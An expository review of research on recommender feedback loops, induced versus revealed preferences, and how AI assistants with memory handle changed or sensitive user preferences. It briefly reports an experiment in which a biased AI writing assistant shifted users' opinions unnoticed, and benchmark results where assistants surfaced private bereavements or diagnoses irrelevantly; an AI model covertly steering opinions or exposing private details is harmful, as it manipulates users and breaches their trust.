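None of these models allows for much boredom. Chaney and colleagues forbid repeat choices as a crude way to represent enjoyment falling with repetition, but their simulated users can still consume an endless supply of similar items without enjoying them any less. In the 2026 simulations, past favourites stay attractive indefinitely. Boredom that sets in fast enough can break a loop, because the person stops clicking and the system finally gets evidence against the old topic.

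Boredom can also make inferred preferences stale. Gravino, Monechi and Loreto (2019), in *Towards novelty-driven recommender systems*, point out that people can get bored of an old favourite, and that a recommender which ignores such changes will push them back towards their former tastes. They call this inertia. Whether boredom helps or hurts therefore depends on whether people have anything else to click on when they get bored.

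Search matters for the same reason. A person who types "gardening" into a search box adds evidence that the feed did little to shape, which means a higher *e* in the small model. Halving times in that model ranged from 14 choices to never, depending on *e* alone, so an estimate of *e* from real behaviour would be more useful than another simulation. The 2026 simulations set the corresponding number at five levels rather than estimating it. Chaney and colleagues come somewhat closer to real data, because they chose the effect of list position to resemble click rates that other researchers had observed, but list position is only one of the ways a feed steers people.

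The simulations also mostly leave out life outside the platform. A friend's book recommendation, a child's new school or another app can change what a person wants and lead them to search for particular things. Chaney and colleagues mix new items in with the recommendations to represent finds from elsewhere, but they do so at a steady rate, whatever happens to the user. Real influences often come all at once, as with a new baby or a diagnosis, which is when a profile is most likely to be out of date.

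Gravino and colleagues tried to detect narrowing in real listening without knowing how songs relate. Their method measures how often a listener is back at the same item after *T* steps. For a random walk on a grid with *D* dimensions, this probability falls in proportion to *T*^(−*D*/2), so the walker returns less often when there are more directions to move in. Between 10 and 100 steps, the probability falls about a hundredfold in four dimensions but about threefold in one.

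On a four-dimensional grid, a collaborative filtering recommender that influenced half of the moves made simulated walkers return as often as they would on a two-dimensional grid. The researchers also compared about 8,000 Last.fm users, with some 51 million plays over nine years, with random walkers on a network that linked two songs if someone had played one after the other. The listeners returned to the same songs much more often than the walkers did, in a pattern close to that of a one-dimensional walk.

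Gravino and colleagues note that this is not direct proof that Last.fm's recommender had an effect. It is also very weak indirect evidence, because the walkers lacked tastes as well as a recommender. Someone who loves an album will play it repeatedly without being recommended it, and would look narrow beside a walker that picks songs at random. A convincing comparison would need real listeners who had not used the recommender.

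### Measuring the effort of leaving

In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) proposed a more direct measure, *Barrier-to-Exit*. It is meant to estimate how much effort a person has to make before a recommender detects that their preferences have changed.

The Barrier-to-Exit calculation uses a person's ratings. For each category and period, it multiplies the stars the person gave each item by how well the item fits the category, then adds up the results to get a score. A five-star thriller with a perfect fit adds 5 to the thriller score, and a five-star romance with a thriller subplot might add 2. The method then sets thresholds two standard deviations above and below the person's recent average. The person counts as having left the category when the score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, and the Barrier-to-Exit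 is the sum of the scores in between.

Suppose a reader's thriller score starts above the upper threshold, then is 20, 15 and 10 in successive quarters before it drops below the lower threshold. Those three scores add up to a barrier of 45. A reader whose score spends only one quarter between the thresholds, at 12, has a barrier of 12. The larger barrier is meant to reflect that the first reader had to give much more evidence before getting away from thrillers.

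But the first reader may simply have lost interest more gradually. The formula doesn't include what the recommender showed, so it can't distinguish someone the system held back from someone who would have changed slowly anyway. Rakova and Chowdhury recognised this difficulty. They used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run for research, whose public data leaves out the lists of films the site recommended. They write that a full analysis would require playing out alternative worlds. They illustrated the measure on a single user and warned that it does not generalise easily across many users.

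Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, nevertheless applied it to a large commercial service, Amazon, using about 51 million book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He wanted to test the theory that companies make preferences harder to change because they profit from making customers easier to predict. About 350,000 people had posted more than 20 ratings. Just over 50,000 of them had left a category by the definition above, for a total of 84,806 exits across 330 categories.

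Rystrøm found that Barrier-to-Exit grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years, after controlling for differences between users and between categories, and for how many ratings a person posted during each exit. The trend is far too strong to be explained by chance in sampling, and it stayed the same when he removed the categories that fitted his statistical model badly. He concludes that leaving a category became harder for these users, but that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

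The sample is one reason for caution, because the reviewers are unusually active, most contributed only one exit, and the few observations from the early years can have a large effect on a long trend. The definition of Barrier-to-Exit also excludes the people who would tell us most. It leaves out anyone who never managed to leave a category, so it can't detect complete lock-in, and anyone whose score fell from above one threshold to below the other with nothing in between.

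Rystrøm points out that Amazon's recommendations probably depend mainly on what people browse and buy, while customers post ratings largely to inform other customers. A rising barrier in the ratings might therefore have little to do with the recommender. The measure is calculated from star ratings, so it would also rise if reviewers became more generous. The study also has no comparison group of readers who bought books without recommendations over the same twenty years. It establishes that a pattern in active reviewers' ratings changed, but it is weak evidence about why.

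### Evidence that the loop is weak

MovieLens has also produced contrary evidence. Nguyen and colleagues studied its users in 2014 and, as Rystrøm reports, found that the films people saw there became slightly less diverse over time. The decline was smaller among users who followed the recommendations than among those who did not, whereas it should have been larger if the recommender were the main cause. Rakova and Chowdhury object that the comparison left out everyone who followed recommendations only some of the time, which probably describes most people. Users also chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with.

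According to Jiang and colleagues, a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic also found that people's own choices did more than the ranking to limit their exposure to opposing political views. This weakens the case for blaming the ranking, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because the ranking learns from those same choices. A study of what people saw at one time can't show how much earlier rankings had shaped those choices.

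*The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites evidence that recommendations can reduce the diversity of people's listening, including a 2020 field experiment on Spotify. It also cites a randomised experiment in online retail as evidence that recommendations can broaden what individuals explore. These findings need not contradict each other, since in the paper's own simulations the results differed greatly between a shop and a music service with identical software.

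Diversity is an imperfect guide to lock-in. A feed can narrow because someone has found what they like, such as a new parent who wants to read only about sleep. It can also stay diverse but be out of date if it rotates through a dozen interests that a person had five years ago and has since dropped.

The steady drift in genres that Sanna Passino and colleagues found among Spotify listeners is more relevant because it concerns changing tastes rather than diversity. Spotify constantly recommends music, so the drift is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in for the typical listener. It is still compatible with considerable path dependence, because the recommendations may have influenced which new genres people moved to. A minority may also have wanted to change genres but hardly done so, even though listeners drifted on average.

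## When is an inferred preference not the person's own?

Suppose a Spotify listener drifts from folk to jazz over four years, partly because the service keeps suggesting jazz, and her profile now shows an interest in jazz. If she merely leaves jazz on when it follows her folk albums, the service has misread her behaviour as a preference. The preference is induced if the suggestions have led her to really like jazz.

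### Clicks with other causes

Trattner's warning about fear and checking applies well beyond video. If a man opens a story claiming his bank is about to fail, finds it is false and closes it, the log still records a click and two minutes of reading about banks.

Shared accounts cause a different mistake. If a father and his six-year-old use one account, every play may reflect what one of them wanted, but the system treats the two as one person who likes both thrillers and cartoons. Koren's one-day terms could account for a single day of unusual ratings, but they would not help much with a child who watches every afternoon.

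Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022) that people give most of their clicks to the few results at the top of a list. A click on the tenth item is therefore better evidence of interest than a click on the first. One correction, *inverse propensity scoring*, divides each response by the chance that the system would have observed it. If users notice the top item half the time and the tenth item one time in twenty, a response to the top item counts twice and a response to the tenth counts twenty times. Engineers have to estimate those chances, and a few heavily weighted responses can swing the result. The method also corrects only for what people had a chance to see, so the man's click on the bank story would still count as interest.

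Purchases can mislead too, as Adomavicius and colleagues note from the many one-star and two-star reviews by confirmed buyers.

### Choices people would rather not make

Impulse is harder to correct for, because the person did want the item at the moment of choosing it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

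Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. The considered self looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's actual ones, which is an assumption about which self has authority. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
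- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the person carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the considered self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second phase the person stays only because one item after another grips the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs *W* in lost time. So

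expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self does not open the app. The table shows three cases, with *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
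| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |

A company that changed its content and saw sessions grow from 10 items to 14 could not tell from that figure whether it had helped its users or taken away most of their benefit. If it kept increasing moreishness, sessions would lengthen to 15 items, where the benefit would reach zero, and any further increase would make users quit. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, although it had only tried to give people what they seemed to want.

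In the model, a moderate amount of moreishness leaves users better off than none if the content that grips them is also more valuable to them.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could help distinguish people who want to keep watching from those who watch on impulse. A company could survey people after sessions of different lengths to check whether longer sessions left them more or less satisfied. It could also count how many people open the app, since longer sessions among fewer users suggest moreish content, which is hard to stop watching. Finally, it could suggest a break, which gives people watching on impulse a chance to leave, while those who still want to watch will carry on afterwards.

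The paper is purely theoretical, so it shows that engagement can mislead but not how often it does. It also assumes that watching doesn't change the person's tastes, so it covers misread preferences but not induced ones.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

A recommender can also influence the preferences it measures. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues that systems which optimise for lucrative preferences co-produce "the preferences they mine". Her argument concerns incentives, but the best experimental evidence covers only what happens when people see a predicted rating before giving their own.

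Adomavicius and colleagues review a series of these experiments, many of them their own. Participants saw a rating that a system had supposedly predicted for them, watched a television programme, and then rated it. The researchers had raised or lowered the displayed rating, so any consistent difference between the groups came from the number on the screen. Raising it by one star on a five-star scale raised participants' own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect also appeared with films, songs and jokes. It occurred both when the researchers invented the predictions and when they altered the output of a working recommender.

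Showing viewers predicted ratings distorts the data that recommenders learn from. Suppose a group of viewers would have given a programme three stars, but the system predicts four. After seeing the prediction, they give it 3.35 on average. The error now looks like 0.65 stars instead of 1, so the company overestimates the system's accuracy, and the next model trains on the inflated ratings.

It is less clear that the viewer likes the programme more than she otherwise would have. She might enjoy it just as much but give it a different star rating. The team found a larger shift when the displayed prediction and the participant's answer used the same format, which suggests that some of the effect comes from how participants choose a rating.

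Another set of experiments used real money. Participants named a price for songs, between 0 and 99 cents, after seeing predicted ratings that the researchers had altered. An extra star raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Careless use of a rating scale is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the shift. But people may pay more for a highly rated song because they treat the rating as information about the song, which needn't change how it sounds to them.

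The effect also has little to do with personalisation. In an experiment with jokes, seeing other users' average rating shifted people's own ratings about as much as seeing a personalised prediction did. When the researchers showed a list of recommended items without any ratings, they found no discernible bias. Most video feeds resemble that list because they show videos without predicted scores. Adomavicius and colleagues add that little research has tested whether the shift lasts even a day. The experiments therefore show convincingly that displayed ratings distort feedback, but they are weak evidence that feeds create lasting tastes.

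### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something may make a person like it more, even if nobody recommends it. Psychologists call this *choice-induced preference change*, and since 1956 they have mostly studied it with the *free-choice* experiment. Participants rate a set of items, such as music albums, then choose between two they rated about equally, and later rate everything again. Typically, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people reduce by revising their opinions.

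Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's tastes change. Ratings vary a little from one hour to the next. Suppose a woman would, on average, give one album 6.5 out of 10 and another 7.5, but today she gives both a 7. When she has to choose, she will probably take the second album, because she does like it slightly more. An hour later her ratings will tend to return to their averages, half a point up for the album she chose and half a point down for the other. The experimenter records a one-point gap and attributes it to the choice, but the choice only revealed a difference that her first ratings didn't show.

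In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the experiment 10,000 times, each time with 80 items and ten participants whose tastes were fixed. The gap appeared after difficult choices but barely after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same contrast, because an easy choice causes little discomfort. So researchers who took the contrast as support for the theory could have mistaken noise for evidence.

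Alós-Ferrer and Shi dispute this criticism in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*. They argue that the mathematical proof behind it is wrong as stated, though they could recover a version of the result. They also note that the gap appears in "blind" choices, where people don't know which item they are picking, so the choice can't reveal anything about their tastes.

Later research still supports part of the effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment with pairs of similar holiday destinations in which the change was still present three years later. It occurred only when participants had made the choice themselves, not when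 a computer had told them which to pick.

Two other experiments found no evidence that choosing an item makes people prefer it more. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* describes one in which participants had to compare the items directly. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes the other, which used gambles with real payouts and a plan registered in advance. Each participant first chose between a target gamble and a new one, which the researchers randomly made either clearly better or clearly worse. Nearly everyone should take the better gamble, so this in effect randomly determined who chose the target and who rejected it. Participants then chose between the target and a third gamble that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Those who had chosen the target the first time picked it almost exactly as often as those who had rejected it.

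These results can be reconciled. Choosing a plainly better gamble involves no sacrifice, so it should cause little dissonance. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they did not test choices with trade-offs. Gambles also have exact odds and payouts, while the appeal of a holiday destination is vague. Choosing a film from a page of similar films is closer to choosing a holiday. Some effect is therefore plausible for recommenders, but these experiments do not show that it is strong enough to shape a user's profile. If the effect requires people to choose for themselves, a video that starts automatically may not produce it.

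### How exposure could change a taste

Choosing is only one way that using a feed could change a person. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives equations for three others that psychologists have studied. The equations represent a person's tastes as a list of numbers, π, and an item as a list of the same length, *v*. The better the two lists match, the more the person enjoys the item.

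*Mere exposure* means that people come to like what they encounter often. Each time the feed shows an item, the person's tastes move a fixed fraction γ of the way towards it:

new π = π + γ(*v* − π)

If γ is 0.1 and the feed shows the same item ten times, the user's tastes move 65% of the way toward it. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra viewing of a made-up product raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

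*Operant conditioning* means that people repeat what rewards them. In this model the reward is surprise, *s*, which compares the person's enjoyment of the current item with a weighted average of their past enjoyment. A pleasant surprise moves tastes towards the item and a disappointment moves them towards its opposite:

new π = π + γ|*s*|(sign(*s*)*v* − π)

*Hedonic adaptation* means that people return to a baseline. Tastes move a fixed fraction of the way back to that baseline, π₀, whatever the feed shows:

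new π = π + γ(π₀ − π)

In a music study that Curmei and colleagues cite, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between the ten-second and one-minute marks.

The equations give different predictions for a feed. The middle column below reports the simulations by Curmei and colleagues, and the last column follows from the equations.

| Effect | The feed always shows the predicted favourite | The feed then drops that topic |
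|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Tastes settle on whatever the feed repeats | Tastes stay where they are until other items pull them away |
| Conditioning | Interest climbs, collapses into boredom and later revives, sometimes for something else | Tastes change only when other items surprise the person |
| Adaptation | Tastes return to the baseline | Tastes return to the baseline |

In this scheme, only mere exposure and conditioning can induce a preference, and only mere exposure produces a steady one. Curmei and colleagues found no sign in the psychological literature of the repeated swings that their conditioning model predicts, and suggest the model may need revising. They did not test any of the models on data from a working recommender.

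They also object to models in which interest grows without limit, because nobody's interest in one kind of content is infinite. That objection applies to the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, in which interests kept moving towards obsession or aversion.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use another rule, in which a person's tastes move towards a recommended item if they like it and away from it if they dislike it. If the feed keeps showing one item, a mild liking or dislike of it becomes total. This makes the original preference hard to measure, because the system learns about it by recommending things, and every recommendation changes it.

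The usual measures of success might not show any of this. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed people only items in the direction their tastes were already moving. When tastes followed the mere-exposure rule, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and variety, because it was designed to keep moving people from one taste to the next.

### Two explanations for one log

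The mere-exposure equation describes how a listener changes. It has the same form as the decaying profile that Sanna Passino and colleagues fitted to Spotify listening, which describes how a company updates its estimate of a listener. A good fit to the log therefore can't show whether the listener is changing or the company is only updating its estimate.

The economist James Heckman studied the same problem in employment data. People who were out of work last year are more likely than others to be out of work this year. They may differ from others in some lasting way (*heterogeneity*), or being out of work may itself have harmed their prospects (*state dependence*). For a recommender, heterogeneity would mean that repeated choices reveal a lasting taste, and state dependence would mean that the earlier choice helped cause the later ones.

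An invented example shows how completely the two can overlap. A service offers 1,200 new listeners a choice between a jazz playlist and a pop playlist on two evenings.

Suppose first that the listeners have lasting tastes. Each has a fixed chance of choosing jazz, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the listeners choose jazz on the first evening. Most of them have a high chance of choosing it, and their average chance is 2/3, so two-thirds of them choose jazz again.

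Suppose instead that all the listeners start out identical, with an even chance of choosing either playlist, and that each choice changes them the way a draw changes the Pólya urn. Half choose jazz on the first evening, and each of those listeners then has a 2/3 chance of choosing it again.

| First evening, second evening | Lasting tastes | Effect of the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz, jazz | 400 | 400 |
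| Jazz, pop | 200 | 200 |
| Pop, jazz | 200 | 200 |
| Pop, pop | 400 | 400 |

These expected numbers match exactly, and they would still match after a hundred evenings, because any given sequence of choices has the same probability under the urn as under the evenly spread tastes. A longer log or a better algorithm for analysing it therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right. Both explanations also give the recommender the same forecast for every listener, so the difference matters only to someone who cares where the preference came from.

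An experiment could separate the two explanations. On the first evening, the service plays jazz to 600 listeners picked at random and pop to the other 600. On the second evening, everyone chooses freely. If tastes are lasting, about 300 people in each group will choose jazz. If the first evening changes people as a draw changes the urn, about 400 will choose it in the jazz group and 200 in the pop group. A result in between, such as 330 and 270, would suggest that both explanations are partly true.

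If the effect depends on people choosing for themselves, an experiment that simply plays them a jazz playlist might miss it. The service could use the method of Alós-Ferrer and Granic and randomly pair the jazz playlist with either a plainly better one or a plainly worse one. Listeners would still choose, but the experimenters would largely determine which playlist they chose.

The service must also stop the recommender from learning from the first evening. Otherwise the jazz group might choose more jazz on the second evening because the home page now puts it first, although the listeners haven't changed. Letting the recommender learn for a random half of each group would show how much of the effect comes from the recommendations. Repeating the free choice a month later would show whether any change in the listeners lasts.

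### A love of jazz that began with a recommender

Suppose the experiment finds that the first evening did change people, and one woman in the jazz group now loves jazz because of it. That doesn't show that the taste isn't hers, since all tastes have causes. If she had grown up with her father's jazz records, few people would say that her love of jazz was really his. If a preference is not a person's own, the reason must be something other than that it has an outside cause, and philosophers disagree about what that reason is.

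The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about *adaptive preferences*, which adjust to what is available. His example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them. The fox neither notices nor controls this process. Elster contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

By this test, the woman's love of jazz is probably her own, because the recommender gave her an extra option. But suppose the service also stopped showing her the folk music she used to play, and she gradually decided folk was dull. Her new indifference to folk then looks like the fox's opinion of the grapes. Elster's idea works well for identifying preferences that people lose when a feed narrows, but less well for those they gain, unless they gained them because nothing else was on offer.

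On other accounts, a preference is the person's own if they endorse it now. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, attribute this approach to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, for whom a motive is authentic if the person wholeheartedly endorses it. The woman is glad to love jazz, so the preference is her own. If someone watches celebrity gossip until two in the morning and wishes he didn't, that preference is not his own, even if no recommender suggested gossip to him. This account fits the considered self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and it treats the influence of her father's records and that of the recommender alike.

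A person's endorsement of a preference is an imperfect test of whether it is their own, because whatever produced the preference may also have produced the endorsement. If people come to like what they have chosen, they will probably also come to approve of liking it. A recommender that changed someone's tastes thoroughly would then pass the test more easily than one that changed them only a little.

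On historical accounts, whether a preference is a person's own depends on how it was formed. Buijsman and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Christman and others, ask whether the process that changed a person's values alienates them from who they are. They acknowledge that philosophers agree on little about which processes are acceptable. They propose one basic condition: the person must be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits their deeper commitments.

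The woman easily meets this condition, because she knows that she didn't listen to jazz before and does now. Changes in opinion can be harder to notice. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant that was biased towards one side. Afterwards, their own opinions leaned towards that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% did when it contradicted that view.

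Awareness of the change may not be enough. Suppose the woman learns that a record label paid the service to promote jazz to her. She might not mind, just as she might not mind learning that her father bought his records only because they were cheap. Then the taste is hers on all three accounts. Or she might feel used and still love the music. The taste would then pass the test of present endorsement but could still be alien to her on a historical account.

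In that second case, what she endorses now seems the better guide to her taste. It would be strange to tell her that the music she loves isn't really hers, and she can object to the label's payment and still consider the taste her own. But her endorsement carries much more weight if she knows how the jazz reached her and can find other music just as easily. The service could tell her about the payment, put folk back on her home page beside the jazz, and see what she plays.

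## What happens when AI assistants remember preferences?

AI assistants should be able to cope with changed wishes better than feeds do, because users can state their preferences directly. A listener whose music service has stopped showing her folk can only search for it and hope the feed adjusts, but she could tell an assistant choosing her music that she wants folk again. An assistant that remembers its users still has to infer most of what they want, though, because people mostly use assistants for tasks such as rewriting an email or planning a trip, and they reveal their preferences along the way without stating them.

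*Assistant memory* means the stored notes or past conversations that an assistant consults in later sessions. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test from Meta and two universities for such assistants, lists several products that combine memory with access to a person's other apps. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people host themselves, keeps a persistent memory and connects to messaging apps and files. Google's Gemini Spark works in the background across Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Maps.

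### From a conversation to an answer

Suppose a man tells his assistant in January that he is vegetarian. In June he asks it how long to grill mackerel, and in July he asks for a restaurant for Friday night.

First, a language model reads the conversation and writes down whatever looks worth keeping. Jiang and colleagues tested two common designs. In one, which they call *textual memory*, the model maintains a single running note about the person, with sections for interests, people and places, and current events in their life. The other, Mem0, is a commercial product that stores short, dated facts separately.

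The second step is summarising, because the running note has to stay short. The histories in the test averaged about 400,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the standard limit for the note was 4,096 tokens. The model read each history in chronological chunks, and after each chunk it could add, edit, remove or merge lines in the note.

The third step is retrieval. A running note doesn't need this step, because the software supplies the whole note with every question. Mem0 converts each fact into a vector, using a method that gives texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. It converts the new question in the same way and fetches the few facts whose vectors are closest to the question's.

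Finally, the software gives the model the note or the retrieved facts along with the question, and the model writes its answer. If the note says "vegetarian", the model will probably recommend a vegetarian restaurant, and the man may not realise that it did so because of a remark from January.

An assistant could avoid all this by rereading the full history each time, but that takes far more tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an average of 417,000 tokens per question with the full history, compared with 5,300 with the running note and 3,600 with Mem0. People can also read and correct the note, which is an advantage over most recommender profiles.

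### How the old preference survives

The January entry can outlast the diet in at least three ways.

An assistant that has stored "is vegetarian" about a man may never overwrite that entry. If he later asks for a mackerel recipe, its memory holds both "is vegetarian" and "asked how to grill mackerel". *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that when old and new entries are stored together like this, nothing marks which one is current. When he next asks for a restaurant, the model has to work out whether he is still vegetarian, and he might have been cooking the mackerel for a guest.

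The system may also retrieve the old entry without the new one. For example, a question about restaurants is much closer in meaning to "is vegetarian" than to a later question about grilling times. *TRANSMEM* (2026), a paper on memory for changing preferences, identifies this as a general weakness of similarity search, because the evidence of a change often doesn't resemble the question it bears on. Dating the facts helps only if the search finds the later one, since the date on an old fact doesn't show whether anything has changed since.

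The summary may also blur an old preference with newer evidence against it. The model might merge them into "mostly vegetarian, enjoys grilling", which loses the order of events. Jiang and colleagues told their models to keep only the resulting profile, not a log of activity. Each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines. At the standard limit, 83% of the ideas that had entered the note remained in some form at the end. Halving the limit reduced this to 63%, and doubling it raised it to 91%. Losing an out-of-date line does no harm, but if the model drops the line about mackerel and keeps the one about vegetarianism, nothing in the note contradicts the old preference.

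### Do assistants notice that a wish has expired?

PersonaMem-v3, which appeared in August 2026, starts from real behaviour on Meta's platforms. To protect privacy, an earlier Meta project had put users with similar interests into groups of about ten, pooled each group's histories and created synthetic users from each pool. Jiang and colleagues took 200 of these synthetic users, with more than a million likes, skips, long views and other events over 30 days. Only about 5% of the events were explicit feedback. GPT-5.5 then generated other data for each synthetic user, including a name, a writing style, private messages, calendar entries and conversations with a chatbot.

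The team traced how interests rose and fell in the original events and found 1,554 sustained trajectories, each tracking one synthetic user's interest in one category. In 77% the user kept returning to the category. Interest faded in 13%, emerged in 8%, and came in a short burst in 1%. A memory system that never discarded anything would therefore be accurate about most of these interests.

These percentages are weak evidence of how long real people's wishes last. Thirty days is a short period, and an interest that fades within a month may return in the next. Each synthetic user also combines events from about ten people, so an interest could appear to fade because of whose events were sampled, even if none of the ten had changed their mind.

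In the test of tracking changes, the assistant answers a question after a short-term preference has expired. It can use only what happened before the question. An AI judge grades the answer and records whether it relied on the outdated preference.

| System | Score | Answers using the outdated preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with a running note | 79.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with the full history | 73.1% | not reported |
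| Coding agents that search the history (three models) | 64.6% to 66.0% | 37% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5 with Mem0 | 56.9% | 51.4% |

A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values for some of these scores, such as 79.7% for the best system.

The two percentages for the best system add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of right and wrong answers. Some answers that used the outdated preference must have earned credit for other things, because the best possible score would have been 74.3% if they had all scored zero. Jiang and colleagues do not give the formula for the score, so the second column is easier to interpret. Even the best system based about one answer in four on an outdated preference, and Mem0 did so in about one in two.

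The agents could search the full history, yet they used outdated preferences more often than GPT-5.5 did with a short note. An agent that finds an old preference must still judge whether it applies. All the GPT-5.5 rows use the same underlying model, so the comparison between types of memory is reasonably fair. Comparisons between companies' models are less reliable, because GPT-5.5 also wrote the fictional users' lives and checked the questions.

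Most of the outdated preferences in this test came from finished projects. Weak answers still brought up car shipping, cruise planning or Spanish practice after the user had moved on. The test is therefore relevant to cases like that of the woman who read about her friend's illness for two weeks. It is less relevant to the man who gave up vegetarianism, because a diet has no natural end date and he never said he had stopped.

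### True, current and unwelcome

An assistant can also go wrong by mentioning something that is still true. If the woman asked for a weekend recipe while her friend was still waiting for the results, she probably wouldn't want the reply to bring up the illness.

PersonaMem-v3 tests whether assistants reveal private information when it isn't relevant. It gives users a recent bereavement, break-up, diagnosis or similar event, then asks an unrelated question. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers when it had the full history, and in 6.5% when it had a running note instead. GPT-5.5 did not benefit from the note. Across three tests of when to leave personal information out, its score fell from 75.4% with the full history to 71.0% with the note, while Gemini's rose from 57.0% to 69.9%.

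The researchers then swapped the two models' notes. Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's note than with its own, and GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 treats anything in a note as safe to reuse, while Gemini treats it more as background. If so, a memory design that works well with one model may work badly with another, and a company that upgrades its model could change how tactful its assistant is without changing anyone's notes.

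### Deleting, rewriting or recording the change

When an assistant has recorded a man as "vegetarian" and he starts eating fish, the simplest repair is to delete the entry. That works if the system is sure he has changed, but if it has misread a single fish dinner, it deletes a correct preference. The deletion also may not last if the system keeps the original conversations and writes new notes from them, because it can infer the same preference again.

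Lu and colleagues also object that deleting or overwriting an entry erases the difference between a preference that changed and one that the person withdrew. In their example, a user asked about notable buildings and got a reply that began by mentioning the user's love of modernist architecture. The user told the assistant to forget that preference, and later asked for striking contemporary buildings to study before renovating a house. Three of the four possible answers appealed to the withdrawn preference, each in different words. If the assistant had simply deleted the preference from its memory, it could not have identified those answers as the ones to avoid.

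Rewriting the old entry is less drastic. The model might change "vegetarian" to "eats fish but not meat", as the running note in PersonaMem-v3 allows. That note had the best results on expired wishes, but the outdated preference still appeared in a quarter of the answers.

*TRANSMEM* describes software that stores changes in a user's preferences. The software flags messages on a familiar topic that mention unfamiliar things, such as mackerel in a conversation about food. It collects several of these messages first, so that one odd remark doesn't trigger an update. A language model then compares them with the stored facts and, if it detects a change, records the old preference, the new one, the kind of change, the reason for it and the date it took effect.

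When the man asks about restaurants, the system finds the facts closest to his question, including the old entry about vegetarianism. It then follows links from those facts to any relevant records of change. This is how it finds the correction to the old entry, which a search by similarity alone might have missed.

The paper tests this on an earlier version of PersonaMem, with two language models and with shorter and longer histories. *TRANSMEM* had the best overall score among the memory systems in all four combinations, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. Leaving out the records of change lowered the score every time.

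However, *TRANSMEM* did less well on questions that ask for a person's latest preference, coming first in only two of the four combinations. In one, it answered 14 of 17 questions correctly, against 12 for the next best method. In the other, it scored 56.75% against 56.60% on 689 questions, a difference of one answer. So there is fairly good evidence that recording changes helps with questions about a user's history in general, but only weak evidence that it helps an assistant identify what the user currently wants. The method also depends on the language model noticing the change.

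### Labelling each belief

HabitusMem instead has a small language model reread part of the person's history for each new request and write a fresh set of beliefs relevant to it. Each belief has four parts: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The scope defines when the claim applies, so that an oat-milk order for one delivery does not affect every later order. The status records whether the claim is active, replaced by a newer preference, or retracted at the person's request. A separate model, the agent, then answers using these beliefs.

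On PersonaMem-v2, a multiple-choice test with invented users, the memory system HabitusMem was right 53.7% of the time with one agent and 48.4% with another. The next best memory systems scored 48.9% and 43.8%. Giving the agents the whole history scored higher, at 56.9% and 52.7%, but used about 60 times as much text.

The labels for evidence, scope and status account for little of this benefit. When Lu and colleagues trained a version without them, accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. When they hid the user's request from the model writing the beliefs, accuracy fell by about 14 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing what to write based on the request.

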